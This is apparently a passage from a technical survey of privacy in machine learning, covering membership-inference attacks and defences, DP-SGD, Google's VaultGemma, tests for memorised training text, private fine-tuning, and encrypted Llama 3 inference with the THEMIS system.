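| Self-supervised, SimCLR | ImageNet photographs | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | ImageNet photographs | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |

Data-free distillation appeared to be the most private of the five in the standard test, but only RelaxLoss leaked more in the canary test.

Part of the increase for self-supervised learning comes from giving the attacker more access. The canary attacks could use the network's internal descriptions, while the standard test used only the finished classifier's answers. The researchers confirmed only for undefended models that canaries leak as much as the most exposed real photograph. For the defences, the canary results are therefore estimates of how much the most exposed record might leak, and a carefully cleaned dataset might leak less.

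### DP-SGD as an empirical defence

Earlier evaluations of these defences had never compared them with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They usually trained DP-SGD with enough noise for a moderate guarantee, with ε of about 4 to 8, and then reported that the new defence was more accurate. Aerni and colleagues considered this unfair because the new defences offer no guarantee. They used training techniques from De and colleagues, reduced the noise until DP-SGD was about as accurate as the new defences, and attacked it with LiRA and several kinds of canary.

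| Accuracy | Noise multiplier σ | ε | Standard test | Canary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.3% | 0.2 | About 3,600 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 91.1% | 0.00625 | 180 million | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| 91.8% | 0.003125 | 1.1 billion | 4.8% | 63.2% |

At 88% accuracy, HAMP leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD. SELENA and data-free distillation were slightly more accurate than the DP-SGD model with 91.1% accuracy, but leaked at least five times as much. DP-SGD needed about as much computation as the most efficient of the other defences.

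These values of ε give no useful guarantee, so the protection must come from something else. Epsilon accounts for an attacker who sees every training update and a record whose gradient is as long as clipping allows. At σ = 0.00625, that gradient would be 160 times the standard deviation of the noise. The attacker in this test saw only the finished model, which combined the effects of more than 12,000 updates.

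Clipping probably also helps, because even with almost no noise it limits how much a mislabelled photograph can change the model at each step. Aerni and colleagues leave a formal explanation to future research. They know of no attack on finished DP-SGD models that beats LiRA, but a stronger attack could raise the leakage figures.

Raising accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% also weakened the protection abruptly, increasing leakage more than sixfold. At that point, SELENA was both more accurate and more private. This fits Feldman's argument that the highest accuracy requires memorising rare examples.

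### The case against strong defences

Developers may not need to protect against such powerful attacks. Jebreel and colleagues critically reviewed 13 well-known membership attacks, which their designers had tested on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They set specific thresholds for their five conditions for a real threat. The totals in the table vary because some papers left out the necessary figures.

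| Condition | Requirement | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | The data cover a whole population, and no matching records have conflicting confidential values | None |
| Little overfitting | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points higher than on new data | 10 of 37 |
| Competitive model | Accuracy is within 5% of the best published result | 12 of 50 |
| Reliable attack | At least 95% of accusations are right when one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 |
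| Affordable attack | The attacker trains at most one extra model and uses a fairly simple test | 5 of 13 attacks |

LiRA was reliable on CIFAR-10, but the model it attacked was only 90% accurate, compared with 99.5% for the best published model. The review bases its cost condition partly on EU data-protection law, which considers the means an attacker is reasonably likely to use. It warns that even a 1% loss of performance can have serious consequences in medicine, especially for rare diseases. It recommends ordinary measures against overfitting and changes to the records or attributes that create a risk, instead of adding noise to everything.

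In 2026, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested part of this argument in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They allowed the attacker 256 shadow models but removed two advantages common in earlier studies. They set the attack's threshold using the shadow models, whereas earlier studies had usually used the target model's scores on known members, which a real attacker does not have. They also assumed that 10% or 1% of candidates were members, where earlier studies had assumed half.

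The researchers also trained better models by altering the training images in more ways, penalising large parameters more heavily, and using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Some models also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary training | Stronger measures against overfitting | Stronger measures and pretraining |
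|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 93.6% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Accusations that are right, if 10% are members | 99.5% | 90.9% | 70.8% |
| Accusations that are right, if 1% are members | 94.7% | 66.5% | 49.1% |

The row for members found still uses thresholds set on the target model. The last two rows use thresholds from shadow models, aimed at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Accuracy and average privacy improved together. On a dataset of traffic signs, LiRA found under 0.3% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate even with ordinary training.

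A version of LiRA that assumes scores vary equally for every record weakens this result somewhat. This assumption makes the attack more stable when models do not overfit. With the stronger measures against overfitting, 96.7% of the records it labelled as members were members if 10% of candidates were, which is above the review's 95% threshold. With pretraining as well, this fell to 83.5%.

LiRA also flagged different records from run to run. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated the whole experiment 12 times with the same settings. At the strictest threshold, LiRA flagged 4,833 records in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. A developer therefore cannot rely on one run to find every record that needs protection.

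As the researchers note, this does not make any particular model safe. For models with the stronger measures against overfitting, their figures imply that in an average run, LiRA identified about 120 of the 50,000 records in at least half of the models trained on them, and raised no false alarms for those records in the models trained without them.

The review's condition on computing effort also seems too strict for small models. Each of the 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took seven minutes to train on the researchers' equipment, or about 29 hours in total. Many attackers could do that, although they would still need suitable data.

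### How an average can decide a ranking

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), from the same university, compared regularisation directly with differential privacy in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*. They concluded that regularisation combined with dropout gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack AUC | Training time |
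|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 0.60 | 59 minutes |
| Moderate regularisation and dropout | 91.8% | 0.56 | 60 minutes |
| Very strong regularisation | 59.7% | 0.50 | 60 minutes |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4.95 | 59.6% | 0.50 | 129 minutes |

On retail purchase records, moderate regularisation raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.4% and lowered the attack's AUC from 0.57 to 0.52. DP-SGD lowered the AUC to 0.50 but reduced accuracy to 61.2%.

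AUC is an average over all records and all false-positive rates, so it can miss severe leaks. An attack that identified one member in 1,000 with certainty and guessed about the rest would have an AUC of 0.5005. A defence that allowed this attack would look as private as DP-SGD by this measure.

The attacks were also weak because they applied a single threshold to every record's error or to the entropy of its scores. Carlini and colleagues had found that a single threshold on error identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The DP-SGD model was a weak baseline too, since De and colleagues had reached 73.5% accuracy with DP-SGD at ε = 4. It would have been fairer to compare the model with 91.8% accuracy to the low-noise DP-SGD model, which had 91.1%.

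Khalil and colleagues found that unusual photographs remained exposed even under their preferred defence, and they plan to measure true-positive rates at low false-positive rates in future work. Regularisation might still rank first in a test with LiRA and canaries. But such a test completely changed the ranking of data-free distillation, so the AUC figures are not enough to show whether regularisation would keep its lead.

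### Which record, and which attacker

Both groups of researchers agree that leakage is concentrated in unusual records, but they disagree about whether to judge a defence by the most vulnerable record or the typical one. Aerni and colleagues argue that people whose records are exposed gain nothing from the safety of other people's records. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an accusation does limited harm if the person can plausibly deny it.

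This choice makes a large difference for undefended CIFAR-10 models. Suppose one candidate in 100 is a member and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. With a true-positive rate of 4%, only 29% of the records the attacker labels as members would be members. For the most exposed photograph, with a true-positive rate of 99.9%, the figure would be 91%. Plausible deniability therefore protects most people but not the most exposed. An attacker can recognise these exposed records in advance, because the shadow models' two distributions of scores barely overlap.

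They also assume different attackers. The attacker in the canary tests trained 63 shadow models, knew how the target model had been trained, and had almost all of its other training data. This realistically describes a developer checking its own model, but not most outsiders, such as the one Knolle and colleagues simulated, who had a single borrowed model.

A developer cannot recall a published model when someone invents a better attack. There is more reason to plan for the stronger attacker if membership itself is sensitive, as with the immunotherapy model, which was trained only on cancer patients. The same precaution would be hard to justify for a traffic-sign classifier.

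Aerni and colleagues excluded pretraining on public data, and Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues did not plant canaries. The pretrained models with 97% accuracy protected typical records well, but neither study shows how well such models protect a mislabelled or very unusual record, where evidence would be most useful.

### Membership attacks on language models

Training even one shadow copy of a large language model is usually too expensive for researchers, so most have used weaker attacks. Some seemed to work well, with AUCs of about 0.8. But the non-members in these tests were often texts written after the model's training ended, so an attack could succeed just by recognising newer text.

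Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random samples of the same collection of web text, then attacked them with LiRA. When each model was trained for one pass over an amount of text set by a standard rule for its size, the AUC never exceeded 0.70, and for the largest model it was 0.55. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so extra computing power would not have helped much.

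The attack worked better on models trained in less typical ways. A model with 140 million parameters had an AUC of 0.75 after one pass through about a seventh of the standard amount of text. In a separate test with the standard amount, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. This matters for fine-tuning, where developers often make several passes over a small, sensitive dataset. Repeating the training examples also increased leakage in the 2026 study of safety classifiers by Hughes and colleagues.

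Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 passages it rated most likely to be members, 713 were. Half of the candidates in that test were members, and if only one in ten had been, about 22% of those predictions would have been right. Many individual predictions also changed with the random order of the training data. These results support the view that membership attacks are a weak threat to typical text in a model's original training data. They are weaker evidence about the most exposed passages, because the study did not plant canaries and its largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones.

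The passages that LiRA identified were not easy to extract either. Hayes and colleagues gave a model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of the 1,000 passages and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. For the easiest member to extract, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Developers therefore cannot use membership tests to determine whether a language model will repeat its training text, and need a separate test for that.

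## VaultGemma: a language model trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any passage in its training text, including unusual passages that membership tests may miss. Until 2025, the largest language models trained this way had hundreds of millions of parameters. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters and which anyone can download.

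Google trained VaultGemma with DP-SGD throughout pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of web pages, code and scientific articles. Most private language models are trained with DP only during later fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected, as Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini had objected. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), describes the training and the first tests.

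### Choosing the size of the model and the batch

Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out such laws for DP. They found that the results depend mainly on the model's size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio,

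σ̄ = σ / B,

where σ is the noise multiplier, B is the average number of text sequences in a batch, and the clipping limit is 1. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. From these runs they fitted a function that predicts the loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the missing words.

To plan a training run, a developer lists combinations of model size M, batch size B and number of steps T that need the same computation:

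operations ≈ 6 × M × B × S × T,

where S is the number of tokens in a sequence. For each combination, accounting software calculates the least noise that meets the chosen ε and δ, and the fitted function predicts the loss. The developer picks the combination with the lowest.

With 10²² operations, the best model size was about 100 million parameters with DP, compared with about 10 billion without it. Ordinary models need roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, but at ε between 1 and 10 a good ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000. Private training uses the computation saved by shrinking the model for larger batches, which reduce the effect of the noise.

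Google refined these laws with further experiments and settled on 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences. It also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make room for larger batches. These figures imply that VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. That is roughly four passes through its dataset of 13 trillion tokens. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

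The noise multiplier was 0.614. Measured across the model's billion parameters, the noise in each averaged gradient had a typical length of about 4% of the clipping limit.

### Random batches of a fixed size

DP-SGD selects examples at random, so its batches vary in size, but computer chips work fastest when all batches are the same size. According to the announcement *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google first loaded the data in uniform batches, then switched to random sampling because it allowed the same privacy guarantee with less noise.

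Google kept the batch size fixed by padding small batches with blanks and trimming large ones. Its 2,048 chips each handled four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, so a batch had room for 524,288 sequences. That is about 1% more than the average batch needs, and the random variation in batch size is much smaller than this margin, so a batch would almost never overflow. Google included the trimming in its privacy calculation, so VaultGemma's ε describes the sampling Google actually used, unlike many published values.

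### What the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At ε = 2, training on one sequence can raise the probability of any output to at most 7.4 times what it would otherwise be, plus δ. If a model trained without a sequence would produce a private sentence from it once in a billion attempts, training on the sequence could raise that to about seven in a billion, which is still too low to be useful to an attacker.

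Repetition quickly weakens this protection. If the same sentence appears in k sequences, the limit on the increase becomes e^(2k):

| Sequences containing the sentence | Combined ε | Highest possible chance of producing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 in a billion |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 14 | About 1 in 800 |
| 10 | 20 | About 1 in 2 |

These are upper limits, and the real chances may be far lower. But repetition was common in the training data. Google sampled documents from its better sources more often, up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. The software also split long documents across several sequences. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma will generally know a fact that many sequences contain, and that it would be better to protect each user's data as a whole where developers can tell which user it came from.

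The guarantee also leaves out the tokenizer, another possible source of leakage, which Google had built without DP for earlier models.

### Five years behind

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019. All scores are percentages. The second column gives the score expected from random guessing.

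| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
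| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | About 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. On the six tests with scores for all three models, VaultGemma averages 43%, GPT-2 46% and Gemma 3 59%. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score looks suspicious because it is higher than Gemma 3's, but even without that test, GPT-2 averages a point more than VaultGemma.

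The comparison does not isolate the effect of DP. VaultGemma had newer training data, a newer design and far more computation than a model of its size would normally need, and these made up for some of the accuracy lost to noise. Gemma 3 also differs from VaultGemma in design and data, since VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 in both. A fairer comparison would use a copy of VaultGemma trained without clipping or noise, which Google has not published.

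The gap to Gemma 3 is widest on TriviaQA, where the model must recall an answer instead of choosing from a list. This fits Feldman's argument about rare cases, since many trivia answers appear in only a few documents.

### Buying accuracy back

More computation helps a private model only up to a point. McKenna and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that any amount of computation could achieve for datasets of different sizes:

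| People in the dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

A loss of 3.73 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 42 equally likely words. A loss of 2.26 corresponds to about 10 words, and a loss of 1.36 to about 4.

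For datasets of up to 100 million people, ten times as much data improves the model about as much as raising ε sixteenfold. For example, 10 million people at ε = 4 give nearly the same loss as 1 million at ε = 64, for similar computation. A developer with enough data and computation can therefore have strong privacy without losing accuracy because of it. At ε = 1, more computation brings almost no improvement beyond about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for 10 million people, or 5 × 10²¹ for 100 million.

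When the training data comes from a billion people, the model's loss hardly depends on ε. VaultGemma's dataset contains about 13 billion sequences, so a weaker privacy guarantee (a larger ε) alone would probably have improved the model little. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well requires data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and roughly 10²³ operations. Without DP, the same amount of computation could train a model 20 times as large.

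These figures are less certain for large models. The researchers ran every experiment with batches of 1,024 and calculated the results for larger batches by assuming that batch size makes no difference at the same noise-batch ratio. When they checked this assumption, smaller batches sometimes gave better results, which they could not explain. The fit between VaultGemma's predicted and final loss is good evidence that the approach works at a billion parameters, but no one has tested it at ten billion.

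No larger or better language model pretrained with DP appears to have come out by late 2026. An August 2026 paper on preference training still describes private pretraining as limited to about a billion parameters, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model.

### Tests for memorised text

Google tested whether VaultGemma repeats its training text by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. An exact match counted as exact memorisation, and a continuation that differed by up to 10% counted as approximate memorisation. VaultGemma had memorised none of the samples, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some.

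This result is consistent with the guarantee, but a random sample contains few of the heavily repeated passages that the guarantee protects least. Zero matches in a million samples is also statistically compatible with a rate of up to three in a million. If the samples were representative, the whole dataset could contain almost 40,000 memorised sequences at that rate.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) looked for repeated passages instead. The researchers started with a public set of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text that many developers have used for training. Each passage appears at least five times in the Pile, and the same second half always follows its first half. The set leaves out passages that a model could complete by repeating a word or copying from the first half. After converting the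 text to VaultGemma's tokens, the researchers had 14,460 usable passages.

| Model | Exact matches | Matches within 10% | Exact matches in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer passages than the ordinary models closest to it. DP may not explain the whole difference, because Llama 3.2 had different training data and Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more.

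Diwan and colleagues could not check whether the passages were in Google's training data, and a model can sometimes complete text it was not trained on. That is hard to believe of one example, in which VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, and produced the second half exactly. General knowledge of language would not help with that, so the hash was almost certainly in the training data, probably many times. The researchers accept that this does not break the guarantee.

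The researchers also tried 200 prompts, such as a request for the phone number of someone with a common first name. Two answers contained details that matched a real person. They do not treat this as proof of memorisation. A public employee's contact details may appear on dozens of web pages, and sequence-level DP would not be expected to hide details repeated that often.

Newer audits deliberately vary how often canaries are repeated. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), for example, plants canaries 1, 3, 10 or 30 times in a set of company emails before fine-tuning a Gemma 3 model on it.

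### More false statements

A model that cannot memorise rare facts might leave them out, or it might make something up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models make things up more often. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the text. Another language model then split each text into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the article supported.

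| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

On science, VaultGemma was no more accurate than GPT-2, although the articles appeared after GPT-2's release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data. GPT-2's training data may have covered some of the same science in other sources. VaultGemma scored between 6 and 11 points below Gemma 2 on all three sets. The two models were trained on the same data mixture, but Gemma 2 is larger, which probably explains some of the gap.

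The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 articles. On the AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were right after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which was not trained on the articles, scored 32.9%. This loss may not show up in standard measures such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Private models often had better perplexity on the same science topics where they made more false claims.

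Automatic fact-checkers make mistakes, so five graduate students checked claims from 30 of the AI articles. In texts with good automatic scores, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims to be true, compared with 43% of the private model's at ε = 16. The source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

Noise seems to cause the errors by flattening a model's predictions, which shifts probability from the right word to wrong ones. Repetition can offset this. In a test with 30 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, GPT-2 trained without DP learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances in each pass, or 900 in all, and at ε = 13 or below it did not learn even facts repeated that often. The thresholds would be much lower in a dataset as large as VaultGemma's, where the same ε requires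 far less noise per batch.

The memorised hash and the missing facts have the same explanation. DP-SGD suppresses rare information, whether a patient's diagnosis or the boiling point of an obscure compound, but lets the model learn common information, even if it is private. A hospital that used such a model to summarise medical knowledge would be most likely to get false answers about rare diseases.

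### Private fine-tuning

Developers can avoid most of these drawbacks by starting from an ordinary pretrained model and applying DP only to the sensitive data they add. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) did this at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. They fine-tuned Mellum, a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters, on the company's internal code at ε ≈ 30. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, so noise is added to the gradients of fewer parameters.

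| | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | – | 8 million | 80,000 |
| Overlap with the correct code | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Quality, rated by a language model | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Longest run of correct lines | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Membership attack, AUC | – | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Private fine-tuning kept 92% of the improvement on the first measure and about 70% on the other two. On the second and third measures, the differences from ordinary fine-tuning are several times the stated margins of error, although Grigorenko and colleagues call them insignificant.

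The private model was trained on only a hundredth of the data, because training on more would have used up more of its privacy budget. No ordinary model was trained on the same 80,000 examples, so it is impossible to tell from the results how much of the change in accuracy or leakage came from DP. An ε of 30 provides no useful limit on membership inference, so the only evidence for this model's privacy is one attack and an average score. JetBrains used the model only for research.

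DP-SGD did much worse on preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people like better. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters barely learned the preferences when trained with DP-SGD at ε = 16. Training took six times as long as usual and needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory on each processor. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and Gupta, 2026) reduces the memory that clipping needs by estimating the length of each gradient instead of calculating it exactly, and reports no loss of quality for a model with 1 billion parameters.

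Jiang and colleagues instead protected less. Their method, PrivDPO, treats the question and both answers as public and hides only which answer the person preferred. That makes the noise much easier to place. For each pair of answers, the gradient is

−β × ψ × v if the person preferred the first answer, and
β × (1 − ψ) × v if the person preferred the second.

Here β is a constant, ψ is the probability the model currently gives to the second answer being better, and v is a direction that depends only on the text. The preference changes only one number, the multiple of v, so PrivDPO randomises that number and adds no noise to the billions of other directions. It multiplies each example's loss by a random factor that averages 1, which avoids computing separate gradients and adds almost no training time.

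| Method | What it protects | ε | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | Nothing | – | 64.8% |
| DP-SGD | The whole example | 16 | 55% |
| PrivDPO | The preference | 1 | 63.6% |
| PrivDPO | The preference | 0.5 | 59.4% |

PrivDPO also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, which ranked 65.2% of pairs correctly at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with no idea which answer someone preferred can guess correctly at most 73% of the time. This limit applies to one choice in one pass through the data. Someone who rates hundreds of answers on political questions could still reveal a general leaning, and private questions, such as one about an illness, are not protected.

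Google researchers have also worked on protecting a company's fine-tuning data from extraction, as described in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues). Like the JetBrains guarantee, this protection does not cover the text used to train the original model. A developer can protect both by fine-tuning VaultGemma with DP, which Google suggests for sensitive fields such as healthcare and finance, but would have to start from a model with much less knowledge.

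## Running Llama 3 on encrypted prompts

Unlike differential privacy, homomorphic encryption hides users' questions from the company that runs a model, because the server computes on data it cannot read. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, used it to run Meta's Llama 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Their system, THEMIS, took just over six minutes to process a prompt of 128 tokens on one H100, a powerful Nvidia data-centre processor.

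### From handwritten digits to Llama

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) puts no limit on the number of operations a server can perform on encrypted data. Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009. *Key Recovery Attacks Against Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* recounts that Gentry started from a scheme that allowed only a limited number of operations, then removed the limit with a step called bootstrapping. In 2016, Microsoft's CryptoNets classified encrypted images of handwritten digits. CKKS, the scheme behind THEMIS, followed in 2017. It calculates with approximate decimal numbers, which suits neural networks because they tolerate small errors.

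By 2025, the systems THOR and MOAI could run BERT-base, a much smaller language model that analyses text but does not generate it. For 128 tokens, Fan and colleagues list 602 seconds for THOR on one A100 processor and 141 seconds for MOAI on one H200.

### Calculating with ciphertexts

CKKS packs many numbers into one ciphertext. The user's software converts a list of numbers into the coefficients of a polynomial, multiplies them by a large scaling factor Δ, and rounds them to whole numbers. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (Garimella, Neda and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical setting of N = 65,536 coefficients, which lets the polynomial hold 32,768 numbers in positions called slots.

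To encrypt the polynomial m, the software picks a random polynomial a and a polynomial e of small random errors. It then calculates

b = m − a × s + e,

where s is the secret key. All coefficients wrap around at a whole number Q, which is about 1,500 bits long. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). The user decrypts it by calculating b + a × s, which equals m + e, and the errors are small enough to ignore. To a server without s, the pair looks random.

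Encryption makes the data much larger. Llama 3 8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers, so a 128-token prompt becomes 524,288 numbers, or about 1 megabyte at two bytes each. These numbers would fill 16 ciphertexts, which take up about 390 megabytes at the typical settings.

When the server adds two ciphertexts, it adds the numbers in matching slots, and the errors add up too. Multiplication also works slot by slot, but it multiplies the scaling factors as well. With Δ = 1,000, for example, 1.5 and 2.25 become 1,500 and 2,250. Their product is 3,375,000, which the server has to divide by 1,000 to get 3,375, representing 3.375. Each division, called rescaling, shrinks Q, and after a fixed number of successive multiplications Q is too small for another one.

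Bootstrapping then makes Q large again. In effect, the server runs the decryption procedure in encrypted form, so it sees neither the numbers nor the key. Bootstrapping is slow and adds errors of its own, so designers try to do it as rarely as possible.

The server can also rotate a ciphertext, which shifts every number by the same number of slots. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine numbers from different slots and therefore need rotations. Suppose the server multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by an encrypted (5, 6). It multiplies (5, 6) by the main diagonal, (1, 4), to get (5, 24). Then it rotates the ciphertext to (6, 5) and multiplies that by the other diagonal, (2, 3), to get (12, 15). Adding the two results gives the correct product, (17, 39).

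After each rotation, the server has to convert the result back into a form that the user's key can decrypt. This takes a lot of computation and memory, so good designs use few rotations. For one of the large matrices in Llama 3 8B, Garimella and colleagues counted 24,579 rotations with a row-by-row method and 272 with a refined version of the diagonal method.

### Why softmax becomes a polynomial

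Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, but Llama 3 also uses exponentials, divisions and square roots. Softmax, for example, turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token:

softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

THEMIS replaces such functions with polynomials that stay close to them over a chosen range of inputs. A polynomial of higher degree fits better, but it needs more multiplications and uses up Q sooner. Fan and colleagues give a formula for a degree that is always high enough. For a range of width 2h and a largest allowed error τ, it is

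d ≥ h × (C/τ)^(1/r),

where C and r depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the width of the range doubles this degree, and a stricter error limit raises it too.

Very smooth functions need a lower degree than the formula suggests. Approximating e^x to within 0.001 takes a polynomial of degree 4 for inputs between −1 and 1, and degree 9 for inputs between −4 and 4. Reducing the allowed error to 0.00001 on the narrower range raises the degree from 4 to 6.

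Attention scores vary too widely for one polynomial of reasonable degree. THEMIS therefore divides all the scores by 2, 4 or a higher power of 2 before applying the polynomial for e^x. It then reverses each halving with the identity

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ².

Softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into weights of 73% and 27%. Squaring these weights and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 88% and 12%, the softmax weights for scores of 2 and 0. Each doubling of the scores requires another polynomial, for the inverse square root, and another round of bootstrapping. Most of the model's 32 layers need two doublings, but the last needs five.

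A few extreme values inside the model can force the server to use a wide range for every value. THEMIS reduces these extremes by mixing the model's internal values, and it adjusts the parameters so that the model's output stays the same. It sets the ranges using the most extreme values recorded on sample text, widened by a factor of 1.2. An unusual prompt could still push a value outside its range, where the polynomial may be far from the function it replaces.

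Fan and colleagues also raised the error limit from 2⁻¹² (about 0.0002) in an earlier system to 0.02 for SiLU, a function that the model applies to 14,336 values per token in every layer. This cut the polynomial's average degree from 64 to 23 and the time for SiLU in one layer from 0.36 to 0.15 seconds, a small saving because a whole layer takes about 11 seconds.

### Six minutes for 128 tokens

Running all 32 layers took 366.4 seconds and up to 58.9 GiB of memory, roughly four times the size of the model's parameters. The time does not include encryption on the user's computer. The researchers also ran their own adaptation of THOR to Llama 3 on the same hardware, and it took 1,651.9 seconds, 4.5 times as long. The table shows how long each part of a middle layer took, in seconds.

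| Part of the layer | Adapted THOR | THEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 27.2 | 4.3 |
| Attention scores, softmax and weighted sums | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| Matrix multiplications before and after attention | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| Bootstrapping | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Everything else | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Total | 60.9 | 11.1 |

Much of the gain came from how the server prepares the model's parameters. The server leaves them unencrypted but must convert them into polynomials before multiplying them by ciphertexts. In the first layer, this conversion took 30.3 seconds in the adapted THOR and 1.1 seconds in THEMIS, which reuses the converted parameters. THOR was designed for BERT on the assumption that the parameters would be ready in advance, so the 4.5-fold speed-up partly reflects a baseline that did not suit the task.

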